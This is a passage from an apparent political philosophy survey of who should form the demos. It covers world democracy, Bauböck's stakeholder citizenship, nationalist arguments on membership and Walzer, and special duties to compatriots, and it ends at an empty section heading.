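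Song fears that a world state could become tyrannical. Kant predicted that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and Rawls expected either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars. A world state would have more means of coercion than any existing government, so its corruption would do more damage. Song's second concern is the loss of pluralism. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that some cultures and religions survive only if they can keep some separation, and a powerful world state might impose uniformity on them. Her third is that each person's voice would be more diluted than in any existing democracy. She adds that the most powerful country might run a world state for its own ends and call its wars police actions.

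Tyranny and uniformity are less of a worry in Wendt's version, which keeps armies dispersed and powers local, than in Kant's monarchy. Dilution is harder to avoid, because although decentralization leaves fewer matters for eight billion people to decide together, each person still has only one vote in eight billion on those matters.

Yet a larger share of the vote does not always give a citizen more control. Dahl and the political scientist Edward Tufte distinguished how much a citizen can influence her government from how much her government can do. A citizen of the Maldives has a relatively large share in electing her government, but that government cannot stop the sea from rising. A tiny share in a body that could limit the world's emissions might give her more control over her future. The same exchange would make no sense for rubbish collection, which her own government can handle.

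### Does democracy need a small country?

*Size Really Doesn't Matter* (Rose, 2006) compared the populations of about 200 countries over forty years with a wide range of economic and social measures. Koenig-Archibugi (2011) reports in *Is global democracy possible?* that, after the study controlled for 27 other factors, larger countries scored higher on Polity IV, an index of democratic institutions, and on political rights as rated by the American organization Freedom House. They also scored higher on Freedom House's ratings of civil liberties, though that result was statistically significant in only one kind of model. They scored lower on the World Bank's measure of voice and accountability, but not significantly so.

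Koenig-Archibugi notes that other studies disagree about whether size helps or hurts democracy. He calls a global democracy possible unless it would lack something that research has found to be necessary, and he finds no good evidence that democracies must be small. India had nearly 1.2 billion people when he was writing, and its 1991 census recorded 114 languages, yet almost 60% of its eligible voters took part in the 2009 general election. Inequality doesn't rule out democracy either. On the Gini scale, where 100 means that one person has everything, the world scored 64 in 1998, while democratic South Africa had scored 59.3 three years earlier. He does think a democracy needs enough central authority to protect people's right to take part and to carry out what they decide, and the world currently lacks it. In his later book, *The Universal Republic*, he considers whether a democratic world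 state would be desirable as well as feasible.

Song replies that the Polity index takes little account of who may vote. It rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, although Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, and it rates the United States as fully inclusive from 1871. A country can meet its suffrage requirement even if only a fifth of the population can vote. This is a serious fault in an index of democracy, but it does less damage to Rose's results than to studies of the nineteenth century, because his data begin in 1960, when women could already vote in most countries. Song's deeper complaint is that such indexes do not measure whether citizens have equal influence, and the Freedom House ratings do not measure this either.

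Rose concluded that a country's size makes little difference. Small countries trade more, but he found few other systematic differences. His study is therefore better evidence that size does no great harm to democratic institutions in existing countries than that it helps them. The world has more than five times as many people as India, so a global electorate would be far larger than that of any existing country.

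The turnout studies seem to give Song only limited support. They find the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta, possibly because voters there think their votes are more likely to matter, or because each politician has fewer people to mobilize. But Song reports that the main difference is between very small countries and all the others, so the studies give no reason to think that people would stop voting if an electorate grew from the size of Brazil's to the size of humanity. If anything, they count as much against a state the size of Brazil as against a global demos. Many scholars since Dahl and Tufte have linked small countries with democracy, but Jugl, in *Small is Democratic ... or Just More Stable?*, asks whether small countries simply have more stable regimes. If so, a small democracy might last longer than a large one without giving its citizens a more equal say.

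### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Critics of global democracy often say that it is impossible or pointless without a global people, or demos. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini distinguishes between the demos as the people who ought to take part in a decision and the demos as a group with enough common ground and mutual trust to make a democracy work. She then examines four versions of the critics' argument, each of which would give a different reason for abandoning the ideal of global democracy.

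| What the slogan might mean | Valentini's answer |
|---|---|
| No decision applies to everyone, so global democracy is undesirable | Some decisions do, including those on borders, trade and climate |
| Humanity could not make global democracy work now | True, but it could still be worth working towards |
| Humanity could never make it work | Nobody has shown this |
| Creating a global people would cost too much | It need not involve a catastrophe |

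On desirability, Valentini has to answer the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that equal votes are fair only among people with roughly equal stakes. Climate policy matters more to Maldivians than to the British, so equal votes on it would be unfair. Valentini would give people a say in proportion to their stakes. She answers the worry that nobody can agree how to measure stakes by arguing that equal voting needs a measure too, since someone must judge that stakes are roughly equal. Her answer is only partly convincing, because citizens of one state can treat their stakes as roughly equal over many decisions, whereas her proposal needs separate weights for each area of policy.

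She accepts that global democracy would not work now. In her example, a democratic climate organization decides that polluters must pay and orders the United States to accept millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Such a vote is hard to imagine, and the United States would almost certainly ignore it. But she points out that abolition was worth pursuing when slavery was widespread, even though nobody could then have proved that a society without slavery was feasible.

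People who think global democracy will never work usually argue that people across the world feel too little solidarity, disagree too much about morality, or can't know enough to vote well. Valentini responds that citizens of large democracies don't feel much solidarity with most of their compatriots either, and that a jobless Spaniard may feel closer to a jobless American than to a rich Spanish banker. India and Canada show that democracy can survive deep differences. International parties could help voters cope with limited knowledge, as national parties do now, and members of the European Parliament already vote more by party than by country.

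Her Spanish example doesn't fully answer Song, though. The banker's taxes help pay the jobless Spaniard's benefits, while the American, however sympathetic, pays nothing towards them. Song asks whether people will support such taxes for strangers abroad, and we can't infer much about that from sympathy among the unemployed.

The argument about moral costs, inspired by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that people become a demos by struggling together against a tyrant, so a global demos would first need a global tyranny. Valentini suggests that a global demos could form in less dangerous ways, such as countries uniting out of fear of nuclear war, or people gradually gaining democratic control over the bodies that regulate trade and finance.

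Valentini thus gives good reasons not to abandon the ideal, but her standard is low. An ideal passes if it is desirable and nobody has shown that reaching it is impossible or would take too great a sacrifice. She wants a stronger international rule of law before a world electorate is given power. Song could accept much of this as advice for the next few decades. They disagree about whether global democracy or agreements between states should settle disputes over trade and migration once basic rights are secure.

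### Tomorrow morning's decision

Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, argues on different grounds that the demos is the state's citizens. He is a political realist, so he judges states by the demands of politics rather than by a prior theory of justice. He follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a state must first secure order and the conditions of cooperation, and is legitimate if it can justify its power in terms that make sense to its subjects. Because what makes sense changes over time, Williams thought that some hierarchical states had been legitimate in the past, though only liberal ones could be today.

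Rodin asks whether a democracy can make a decision without first arguing about who should make it. He thinks the all-subjected principle fails this test because it gives a criterion for belonging to the demos but no usable list of voters. Under his *all-attested principle*, the demos consists of those who hold the right to vote when the decision is due. It can still grow, because if it comes to make sense to existing citizens that an excluded group belongs among them, the state must give that group the vote or lose its legitimacy. Until then, Rodin holds, outsiders may have a claim of justice against the state but no complaint about its democratic legitimacy.

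Rodin is right that a working democracy needs a settled list of voters. But any settled list passes his test, including an unjust one or a permanent register of every adult on earth. Switzerland had a settled list for federal votes in 1970, and it excluded women. On Rodin's principle, that exclusion would have become illegitimate only once it stopped making sense to the men who could vote. Williams said that a state owes a justification to everyone it claims the right to coerce, which plainly included Swiss women, but Rodin narrows this to citizens with a vote. Song's account handles this case better because she can call the exclusion undemocratic whatever the voters thought of it.

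### Residents and neighbours

Song would still let the rival principles adjust the state's demos at the margin, especially by giving the vote to resident non-citizens. The French nurse in Edinburgh lives under British law every day, and adding her to the electorate would not make it unstable. Song requires only that such changes be compatible with political equality among existing citizens.

For people abroad, Song prefers arrangements that leave each state's electorate unchanged. States can sign treaties limiting the harm they do to one another. They can exchange seats in their parliaments, so that French representatives might speak and perhaps vote on some matters in London, and British ones in Paris. Miller's version would let foreign representatives speak but not vote. Randomly chosen Mexicans and Americans could also meet to recommend policies on trade and migration. Hungarians could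 use any of these methods to object to the Austrian dam. If they could only speak, they would have to persuade Austrians, who could still build it. Song admits that powerful states could treat such representation as a token gesture.

### Which states?

Song's reasons support states that do what she describes. A dictatorship that imprisons its opponents doesn't secure equal rights, and its rulers don't answer to the people of its territory. Her argument may favour turning it into a democracy within its present borders, but it doesn't support the regime, and the borders may be part of the problem.

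Miller applies nearly the same values to how borders are drawn. Where one cultural group wins every vote and makes no concessions to the others, he thinks political equality may require new units within a federation, or secession. Where two countries' interests are so intertwined that neither can decide anything without seriously affecting the other, political equality may favour merging them. In a footnote, Song mentions past injustices and permanent minorities as possible reasons to move a border. Together these points make her argument less conservative than it first appears, because it favours territorial states as a kind of unit but leaves open where many of the borders between them should go.

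The United Kingdom and an independent Scotland could both protect equal rights, sustain trust and give representatives a known electorate. Song's reasons therefore can't settle whether Scotland should be independent, or whether Scots in London should vote in the referendum on it.

They also leave room for several levels of government. Miller's example is Oxford City Council, which decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and nobody thinks that makes it undemocratic. A world assembly with a fixed electorate could in principle have a similarly narrow remit, such as emissions. Song would resist this, preferring agreements between states because people already trust their own states and can hold them to account. Miller, too, thinks that international rules can be legitimate without direct democratic control. On emissions, a person would have either a very small say in a body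 that can act on the whole problem or a larger say in a state that must persuade all the others.

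## The case for membership by stake in a polity's future

Song explains what a demos needs to work, but says less about which demos a particular person belongs to. In *Democratic inclusion*, Bauböck (2018) starts from that person and asks how far her life depends on a polity's future. He also thinks theorists have expected one principle to settle too much. It seems to him that there are separate answers to the questions of whose interests a government must weigh, whose rights it must protect and who its citizens are.

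### What counts as a stake

Bauböck uses "polity" to mean any self-governing political community, which can be a state, a city or the European Union. Under his stakeholder principle, everyone whose "individual autonomy and well-being" depend on a polity's "collective self-government and flourishing" has "a claim to citizenship in that polity".

Bauböck defends membership by stake by pointing out that a person who belongs to no political community is in a very precarious position, because no government is responsible for her. Belonging to one doesn't make her safe, since governments have also robbed and killed their own members. She needs a polity that protects her freedom and livelihood, and so does everyone else who depends on that polity. He concludes that they share an interest in governing it together and in its success.

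A person's stake, in this theory, is in belonging to the polity, which will decide many things that matter to her. The word can mislead, because people also have stakes in single decisions and in companies. A retired voter without children has little to gain or lose from a new school curriculum, yet her vote in a referendum on it counts as much as a parent's. Unlike company shares, her stake can't be sold, and a larger one wouldn't give her more votes. Bauböck (2017), in *Drei demokratische Inklusionsprinzipien*, a shorter German version of the theory, gives the sale of citizenship to rich investors as an example of including people wrongly. An investor may have millions at risk in a country but no real tie to its political life.

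A stake doesn't require enthusiasm for politics. Bauböck counts even the monks of a reclusive order as stakeholders, because they would be worse off stateless or under an autocrat. To judge how strong someone's ties are, he borrows the idea of a "genuine link" from the International Court of Justice, which used it in a 1955 dispute over nationality. He offers no uniform measure, such as years of residence or a feeling of belonging, because what counts depends on the kind of polity. Growing up in Linz doesn't give someone a claim to vote there after moving away, but growing up in Austria may be enough for an emigrant to keep Austrian nationality.

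### What the other two principles are for

Bauböck keeps the all-affected interests principle but gives it a narrower role. People whose interests a decision will affect have a claim to have those interests represented while the decision is being made. Goodin's version of the principle includes virtually everyone in the demos. Bauböck argues against it that setting the agenda belongs to those entitled to choose the legislature, so outsiders have a claim only about options already on the agenda. That leaves a gap, because a government can badly harm foreigners by never considering an option, such as cutting its emissions.

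Governments could hear outsiders in several ways. They could consult one another, or hold a joint referendum on a nuclear plant near a border. Bauböck would require a majority in each country, because in a single count the larger country would decide for both. Koenig-Archibugi has proposed that non-residents elect members of every national parliament, with more of these seats in states that control more of the world's income. Bauböck could accept foreign delegates who speak or even vote on particular measures, but not delegates who help set the agenda, because they would then be governing somebody else's polity.

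Miller, one of seven critics who respond to Bauböck in the same book, would drop the principle. Suppose Britain raises its sales taxes to pay for health care, Britons take fewer holidays, and a beach bar on a Greek island closes. Miller argues that the owner has no claim to a hearing in London, because anyone who opens a beach bar should expect bad years. He prefers a rule against seriously harming people abroad in ways they cannot reasonably avoid. This rule explains better than Bauböck's wording why a farmer whose fields will dry out because of a foreign dam should get a hearing and the bar owner should not. Bauböck's German version comes closer to Miller's rule, since its summary mentions only interests that a decision affects negatively.

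Bauböck's version of the all-subjected principle entitles people under a government's jurisdiction to equal protection of their rights and a way to contest its actions, through courts, ombudsmen and protest. He denies that the principle makes them members. His main example is Algeria, which France treated as part of its own territory until 1962. If being subject to French law had given Algerians a claim to membership, France would have owed them equal votes in France, and they would have had no claim to independence.

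To show that the two principles leave something out, Bauböck imagines a wise monarch who appoints a government. The government weighs every interest its policies affect, protects everyone's rights equally, obeys independent courts and lets people protest. It satisfies his versions of both principles, but no one elected it. Defenders of the principles will object that their own versions include a vote. Bauböck answers that those versions are circular, because the people create the government, but the reach of the government's power determines who the people are. In correspondence, the political theorist David Owen compared lawmaking to promising, where I may decide what to promise because I am the one my promise will bind. Bauböck replied that I exist before I make any promise, and that a people must also exist before it makes laws.

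### Four people and a dam

The table applies the three principles to four people and one state, Austria, which is planning its dam on the Danube.

| Person | Under the affected principle | Under the subjected principle | Under the stakeholder principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Turkish cook who has lived in Linz for ten years without Austrian citizenship | Austria weighs her interests in decisions that affect them | Equal protection, access to the courts, freedom to protest | Austrian citizenship if she applies, and a vote in Linz even if she doesn't |
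| A Canadian tourist in Vienna for a week | Consideration if a decision would affect him, such as a tax on visitors | Basic rights during his stay, but no right to work or settle | Nothing |
| A Hungarian farmer downstream of the dam | A hearing before Austria decides, and a justification | Nothing, since Austrian law doesn't govern him | Nothing in Austria |
| A Zambian engineer whom Austria has refused to admit | Consideration when Austria makes its immigration rules | Protection, if her claim to enter Austria is stronger than her claim on any other country | Nothing unless she settles there |

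The farmer may lose his living because of the dam, but he gets only a hearing. The cook may not care about the dam, yet as a citizen she could vote for the parliament that approves it. Bauböck accepts this because her vote also covers everything else Austria decides. But a hearing does little for the farmer if officials can ignore it. Owen argues that the right to a justification must include a right to challenge decisions made without taking the affected people's interests seriously. A court could then send the dam back to the planners if they had never considered the farmer's evidence.

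The point about protecting tourists comes partly from Joseph Carens, a political theorist known for defending open borders. Bauböck had written that tourists would hardly qualify for equal protection. Carens points out that they do qualify for basic rights and liberties but lack a resident's right to work, to stay and to use most social programmes, and that this difference also needs a justification.

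Abizadeh would give the engineer a part in making Austria's border rules. Bauböck agrees that border controls can coerce people like her, especially refugees, but he thinks this entitles her to protection, not membership. Miller doubts that even her claim to protection rests on coercion. He thinks a refugee who reaches Austria has a claim on it because what happens to her now depends on Austria, whether or not it has coerced her.

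### Why there must be several polities

Bauböck's principle presupposes a world of many polities with boundaries between them. He regards this as one of the conditions that make democracy possible, much as Rawls thought justice had background conditions such as moderate scarcity. Without boundaries, he argues, nobody could say to whom a decision applied, and there would be no relations between polities, which he thinks are an essential part of politics. People would also be unable to leave. Bauböck draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that members can influence an organization by complaining or by leaving, and he thinks complaints lose their force when leaving is impossible.

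Carens finds these reasons weak. An isolated community that had never met another could still have disputes and ways of settling them, and it would be odd to deny that this was politics. On the inability to leave, he argues that a person might prefer a world democracy she could not leave to having no say in worldwide decisions about the climate. In his German version, Bauböck credits Carens and concedes that an island society without outside contact could be a democracy. He relies instead on history, in which political communities have always formed alongside others, and on the fact that questions of inclusion arise only where there are boundaries.

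That is a reasonable starting point for a theory of citizenship today, but it doesn't rule out a world assembly with a narrow remit, since Bauböck puts cities inside states and states inside unions. His better argument is that a self-governing people must control its own agenda, and no global people does so now. We can't tell whether one ever could from the fact that many polities exist, because that depends on institutions.

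He also assumes that most people stay where they are, citing a United Nations estimate that a little over 3% of the world's population have lived outside their country of birth for more than a year. He thinks it would be hard to sustain democracy at all in a state where most residents were foreigners and most citizens lived abroad.

### States, cities and unions

The same principle gives different membership rules for states, cities and unions of states, because people depend on each in different ways.

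In states, people become citizens at birth and normally remain citizens for life. Bauböck thinks newborns belong even though they have contributed nothing and have no political opinions, because a state is a community that continues across generations. Automatic citizenship also prevents most statelessness and makes it harder for rulers to exclude opponents or hand out membership to supporters. He thinks immigrants should be entitled to citizenship once they have lived in the country long enough, and he is suspicious of any further test. Emigrants can keep their citizenship and pass it to their children, but it should lapse for more distant descendants who never return.

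In cities, membership should follow residence. Linz provides services to whoever lives there, and anyone legally resident in Austria may move there, so the city has no reason to distinguish people born in Linz from Austrians born elsewhere or from foreigners. When Bauböck was writing, twelve European Union countries had opened local elections to foreigners of any nationality. Austria's Constitutional Court rejected this in 2004, ruling that "the people" means those with Austrian nationality. A German who moves to Linz can vote in its elections under European Union law, but the Turkish cook cannot. Bauböck would not let Linz choose its own rule either, because the rule determines who the people of Linz are in the first place.

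In a union of states such as the European Union, every citizen of a member state is automatically a citizen of the union, so Britons lost their EU citizenship when the United Kingdom left. In the United States, national citizenship comes first, and an American citizen becomes a citizen of whichever state she lives in. Bauböck thinks these links between citizenships give each person a stake in both levels of government.

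Carens compares citizenship by birth to feudal rank, because people born in rich countries inherit opportunities that border controls deny to others. Bauböck instead blames inequality between countries and closed borders. The European Union combines citizenship by birth with free movement, and open borders would do little for people too poor to move. This is a good defence of registering babies as citizens. But as long as borders are closed, the right to enter and stay is among the most valuable things an Austrian baby inherits, and the Zambian engineer has good reason to connect that right with citizenship by birth.

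Practice also differs greatly from the theory. Many European states pass citizenship down without limit to descendants abroad, while long-settled residents may have to wait years and pass tests. The law professor Peter Spiro titled his response to Bauböck "Stakeholder theory won't save citizenship".

### Would subjection be enough?

Iseult Honohan, a political theorist in Dublin, thinks that Bauböck gives up on the all-subjected principle too soon. She interprets it through the republican idea of *domination*, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. Like James, she distinguishes the tourist from long-term residents such as the cook, for whom leaving gets harder every year. Courts can protect the cook from some abuses, but Honohan argues that the cook also needs a share in making the laws to be free of domination. Her test is clearer than Bauböck's, because an official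 can check where someone lives more easily than whether that person's well-being depends on Austria's flourishing.

The Algerian case is harder for her. She answers that Algerians were subject to France in a different way from people in metropolitan France, and were not part of the same web of mutual dependence. That seems right, but it means that a people is defined by mutual dependence rather than by subjection to a common authority. Her principle is then very close to Bauböck's, and she sees the two as continuous.

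Honohan and Bauböck disagree about whether long-term immigrants may refuse citizenship. Honohan is willing to make it compulsory for them, because self-government suffers when many residents have no vote. Bauböck wants immigrants to choose, and worries about obligations between states. The Austrian monarchy automatically naturalized foreigners after ten years until 1833, when it stopped because their countries of origin protested. Honohan notes that such conflicts matter less as more states accept dual citizenship.

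Owen would separate citizenship from the right to elect the legislature, which Bauböck mostly keeps together. He agrees that stake determines who the citizens are, and thinks all of them should have a vote on constitutional questions, such as Ireland's 2004 referendum, which ended automatic citizenship for everyone born there. But he sees compelling reasons for letting all adults who live under the laws elect the legislature that makes them. The cook could then vote for Austria's parliament while keeping only Turkish citizenship, as settled foreigners can in New Zealand's national elections. For anyone with good reasons not to change nationality, this improves on Bauböck's rule. One drawback is that citizens abroad could help rewrite a constitution they do not live under, while the cook, who does live under it, could not.

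### Citizens without a vote

Bauböck distinguishes citizenship from the right to vote. Children and people with severe cognitive disabilities are citizens because they belong to a community that spans generations, but they need not have the vote. Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson object that this creates a new class of people who live in a society without helping to govern it, like the Turkish guest workers whose exclusion from German citizenship started much of this debate. They argue that if people earn citizenship by belonging to a society, its politics should adapt to them. For example, people who know a disabled woman well could observe how she responds to different living arrangements and bring what they learn into public decisions. Kymlicka and Donaldson extend this argument to domesticated animals, a step Bauböck rejects.

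Bauböck anticipated some of this. He thinks that governing adults without their consent degrades them, however kindly it is done, but that treating children as children does not, provided they take part in decisions about their own lives. He opposes giving parents extra votes, which would break the rule of one person, one vote. Kymlicka and Donaldson complain that he never explains how children could take part in governing society. Owen proposes that every voter cast a second vote to fill a few reserved seats in parliament. Adults would still choose the members, but those members would speak for children and could send back bills that affect them.

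### Can anyone identify the stakeholders first?

Miller asks what connects a person's freedom and well-being to those of her polity. If the connection is that people are better governed in a polity of their own, it will often not hold. Slovaks, for example, did not obviously become freer or better off when Czechoslovakia broke up. If the connection is psychological, the monks have no stake, and neither does a rich financier who could move himself and his money tomorrow. But a woman who loves France from afar, celebrates its football victories and grieves over its terrorist attacks would have a stake in France.

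Bauböck does not have to accept either version. He could define a person's stake as how much a polity's institutions will shape the rest of her life, regardless of how she feels about them. The cook's pension, her children's schooling and her right to remain depend on how Austria is governed for the next forty years. The monks also have a stake by this definition, but the distant admirer of France does not. The financier is a borderline case, which is probably the right result.

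However, this test works only where the institutions already exist. We can see that the cook has a stake in Austria because its schools and pensions already exist, but we can't tell in the same way whether the woman in London has a stake in an independent Scotland. Bauböck accepts that the legitimacy of borders must be settled before individual claims to membership, and he calls the question of who should vote in independence referendums "particularly perplexing".

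Bauböck proposes two tests for a group that wants to govern itself. Its claim must be compatible with the equally legitimate claims of other polities. It must also represent either the citizens of an existing polity or a potential citizenry that has wanted self-government for some time and has experienced its absence as oppression. But no one can tell whether a claim represents the Scots without already knowing who the Scots are, and the answer may change if Scots in London count. Bauböck had insisted against Owen that a people must exist before it makes laws. Yet his own principle has the same circularity, because it identifies members by their dependence on a polity and a new polity by the wishes of its future members.

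Like Whelan's circle, this one is a minor problem in an established state that is only adding members such as the cook. It is a much more serious one for secession, partition and the founding of new unions, where the polity's membership is in dispute.

Miller would use shared national identity to help decide where borders go, and subjection to the law to decide who gets a vote inside them. Bauböck rejects nationality as a general rule of inclusion because it lets a majority decide which immigrants are welcome based on its idea of itself. But he also holds that national minorities can be entitled to autonomy, and sometimes to independence, when a state oppresses them. If such a minority is a people before it has any institutions of its own, then dependence on those institutions cannot make it a people.

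## The case from national self-determination and duties to compatriots

For nationalists, a shared national identity makes a minority a people even before it has its own institutions. David Miller defines a nation as a group with a common identity, including shared values and an attachment to a territory, that wants to govern itself, whether or not it already does. By this definition, the Scots are a nation inside a larger state, and the Kurds are a nation spread across several states.

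### Trust among strangers

Song leaves open whether solidarity has to come from a shared nationality. Miller thinks an ambitious democracy needs a shared national identity because of what its citizens are expected to do.

Miller gives two reasons why democracy depends on solidarity. Solidarity leads people to obey laws they voted against, out of respect for opponents whom they expect to do the same. It also makes a majority unwilling to force through policies that others could never accept. Suppose farmers agree to a fuel tax because city voters promise to keep rural hospitals open. No court will enforce the promise, so the farmers need some confidence in people they will never meet. *National identity, political trust and the public realm* explores John Stuart Mill's idea that such confidence rests on patriotic fellow-feeling. People who negotiate in public must be willing to change their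 position and believe that others are negotiating in good faith too. Redistribution, which Song also ties to solidarity, needs similar confidence because taxpayers must trust recipients not to cheat.

Some theorists think any group can develop enough solidarity by cooperating for long enough, while others think it also needs a shared identity that predates its politics. Miller suggests the answer may depend on how much one expects of democracy. Regular elections require less of people than a system in which they mostly persuade one another by argument.

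Abizadeh (2004), in *Liberal Nationalist versus Postnational Social Integration*, separates the claim that liberal democracy cannot survive without nationalism from the moral defence of some kinds of nationalism. The survival claim is more vulnerable. Føllesdal, in *The Future Soul of Europe*, doubts that nationality is the only source of trust and finds Miller's pessimism about the European Union premature. Switzerland is a stable democracy with four national languages, but Miller counts the Swiss as a nation too, who share a common identity on top of their local ones. But if every stable democracy counts as a nation, no stable democracy could be evidence against the theory. And if centuries of fighting, trading and voting together made the Swiss a nation, then politics produced their common identity.

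A safer claim is that a shared identity makes trust easier and that nobody can create one quickly. That is a good reason to be cautious about splitting or merging peoples, but it doesn't show that only nations can be democracies.

### Choosing new members

Miller also thinks nations have a claim to govern themselves. With a state of their own, members can carry out their duties to one another through taxes and public services, protect their culture, and decide their future together. Under Soviet rule, for example, Estonians had schools and a literature in their own language, but they had no say when Moscow's industrial plans brought in large numbers of Russian-speaking workers.

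*Membership*, a chapter of Walzer's 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*, defends control over admission in particular. Theories of justice usually address how the members of a community should share out money, offices and medical care. Walzer thinks they skip the first good a community distributes, membership itself. Existing members give it to newcomers according to the kind of community they want.

He compares countries with neighbourhoods, clubs and families. Anyone who can pay the rent may move into a neighbourhood. Countries are more like clubs, which choose their new members but can't stop old ones from leaving. They are also like families, because their citizens often feel bound to take in "relatives" from abroad, as the two German states took in millions of Germans whom Poland and Czechoslovakia had expelled.

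Walzer's main argument is that cultures can stay distinct only if either neighbourhoods or states can restrict who enters. If states opened their borders, he predicts, neighbourhoods would begin to defend themselves against newcomers, and the world would fill with "a thousand petty fortresses". Seventeenth-century English parishes, for example, paid for their own poor relief and so tried to keep out anyone likely to need it. A world state could stop neighbourhoods from excluding people, but he thinks local cultures would then fade within a generation or two.

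Pomona College's course notes, *Who Is a Member?*, record a student's objection: if it is good for nations to preserve their culture by excluding outsiders, why isn't it good for neighbourhoods? A culture may also survive without a closed border. Any Finn may move to the Åland Islands, where most people speak Swedish, but a newcomer normally needs five years' residence and adequate Swedish to vote for the islands' parliament or buy land freely. The islands have kept their language under roughly these rules for about a century.

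Walzer puts limits on the right to exclude. A community must help strangers in urgent need when it can do so without much risk or burden. His example is White Australia, which kept out non-European immigrants while holding vast empty lands. He thinks that if starving people had arrived from Southeast Asia, Australians would have had to give up either some of the land or their homogeneity. A new state must also accept everyone already living there, and a democracy must open citizenship to the residents it admits. Otherwise its citizens rule the other residents as tyrants, as Athenians did with resident foreigners and Europeans did with guest workers.

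Estonia after independence is a hard case for Walzer. It restored citizenship to citizens of the pre-war republic and their descendants, but most Soviet-era settlers had to apply and pass a language test. About a third of the population began without citizenship. Walzer allows conditions on naturalization, but he also holds that the people already living in a place first decide what membership means. By that standard, Estonia's initial list of citizens was unjust, even if its history makes it understandable. *Moral Membership in a Postliberal State* (2011) questions more generally whether his idea of a community with shared moral understandings fits diverse modern societies, especially the United States.

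### Where does one nation end?

Abizadeh (2012) argues in *On the Demos and Its Kin* that cultural nationalists and democrats both need to know who the people are before they can judge whether political power is legitimate, because both justify power by appeal to the people over whom it is used. Cultural nationalists consider power legitimate when it expresses the people's culture, and democrats consider it legitimate when the people rule themselves.

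Democrats who cannot say who belongs to the people often adopt the nationalist's answer, that a people is a group with a common culture. But cultures rarely have clear boundaries. Dialects change gradually from village to village, and a map of religions seldom matches a map of languages. Someone has to decide which differences count, and this raises the externality problem again, because the people left out get no say. Nationalists who want a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's decision then turn to ancestry. Abizadeh's example is the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who began by defining the nation by its language and ended up relying on descent.

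Alsace followed this pattern. When Germany annexed it from France in 1871, German scholars pointed out that most Alsatians spoke a German dialect. French writers replied that Alsatians felt French, and Ernest Renan later called a nation's existence "a daily plebiscite". Neither government held a plebiscite, in 1871 or when France took the region back in 1918. In 1918 the two sides would have disagreed about whether the Alsatians who had left for France and the Germans who had moved in since 1871 could vote. France then issued identity cards that sorted the inhabitants by where their parents and grandparents came from, and expelled many of those it classed as German.

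Abizadeh's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that a nation existed first and then authorized its own borders. It is weaker against the argument from trust, which doesn't require nations to be older than politics. French schools taught the children of Breton and Occitan speakers to be French, and often did so harshly, but those children's great-grandchildren may still trust one another. Nations can also have vague edges and still be distinct in clear cases, such as the Portuguese and the Koreans.

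But in a place like Alsace, "let the nation decide" gives no answer, because each nation would decide differently. Abizadeh would treat the demos as unbounded in principle, so no nation could settle the border by appealing only to its own members. Walzer would divide the territory if its people could not share a citizenship, but there is no obvious place to draw a border through a mixed town. The Austrian socialist Otto Bauer proposed, for the empires of Central and Eastern Europe, that nations have no territory and instead run their own schools and tax their own members wherever they lived, much as churches do. Walzer objects that nations grew up around particular places, and that welfare and education are easier to organize by territory. Still, under Bauer's plan, Alsatians would not have had to belong to whichever nation held the land.

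### Owing more to compatriots

Many people who care little about national self-determination still think they owe more to compatriots than to foreigners. A *special duty* is owed to particular people because of some relation to them, such as a parent's duty to her own child, while a general duty is owed to everyone. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, recalls William Godwin's eighteenth-century example of a fire in which you can save either your mother or a great public benefactor. Godwin chose the benefactor, and most people since have found that hard to accept. Singer (2004) holds that we have as great an obligation to help a stranger as to help a neighbour's child. But most compatriots are strangers to each other, so our views about mothers don't settle what we owe to compatriots.

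On one view, the relationship itself creates the duty. *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (Abizadeh and Gilabert, 2006) discusses Samuel Scheffler's claim that valuable relationships give rise to "underived" responsibilities, which do not rest on any more general duty. Someone who visits you in hospital only because it makes the world slightly better has misunderstood friendship. *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller, 2005) extends this idea to nations. For an attachment to create such duties, it must be valuable in itself, the duties must be integral to it, and it must not rest on injustice, which rules out a criminal gang. Miller thinks national communities qualify. The last condition is awkward for nations that took their land by conquest, though he could answer that their members' attachment today does not depend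 on the conquest.

Other philosophers appeal to reciprocity. Compatriots pay taxes, obey laws and may have to fight for one another, so they owe one another a fair return. Goodin points out that this would explain why states may often treat their own citizens *worse* than foreigners, since citizens bear burdens in exchange for benefits. A state may conscript its citizens and tax them even when they live abroad. It may dam a river if this harms its own citizens downstream, but not if it harms people in another country. If special duties merely strengthened ordinary ones, states would have to be more careful about harming their own people than about harming foreigners.

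But Goodin thinks reciprocity picks out the wrong people. Guest workers may contribute for decades without getting full benefits, while people born with severe disabilities get benefits even if they will never contribute as much as they receive. Strict reciprocity would admit the guest workers and exclude the disabled citizens. Hardly anyone accepts that exclusion, so reciprocity cannot be the only basis of what compatriots owe one another.

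Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base special duties to compatriots on a shared state. Blake argued in 2001 that, because coercion invades autonomy, a state must justify its laws on property, contracts and taxes to each person living under them. The poorest can ask why the law leaves them with so much less than others, so the state owes its members some limit on inequality. It owes foreigners help to reach the conditions of an autonomous life, but not a limit on how much richer its citizens may be. Nagel argued in 2005 that a state also acts in its members' name and expects them to accept responsibility for its laws. He thought the demand for equality comes from coercion and this joint authorship together, while outsiders still have human rights and a claim to humanitarian aid.

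Nagel's conclusion about borders is almost the opposite of Abizadeh's. He thought that although a state enforces its immigration laws against foreigners, it does not owe them the justification it owes citizens, because it does not ask them to accept those laws as their own. This oddly implies that a conqueror who ruled by force alone would owe his subjects less justification than one who claimed to govern on their behalf. Nagel answered that even colonial rulers usually claim to rule by more than force, but his answer does not cover a ruler who makes no such claim.

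Neither Blake's argument nor Nagel's depends on nationality. Both imply that the Turkish cook in Linz should have much the same claim to economic equality as her Austrian neighbours, and that a woman of Austrian descent who has always lived in Argentina should have no such claim against Austria.

### Lifeguards and states

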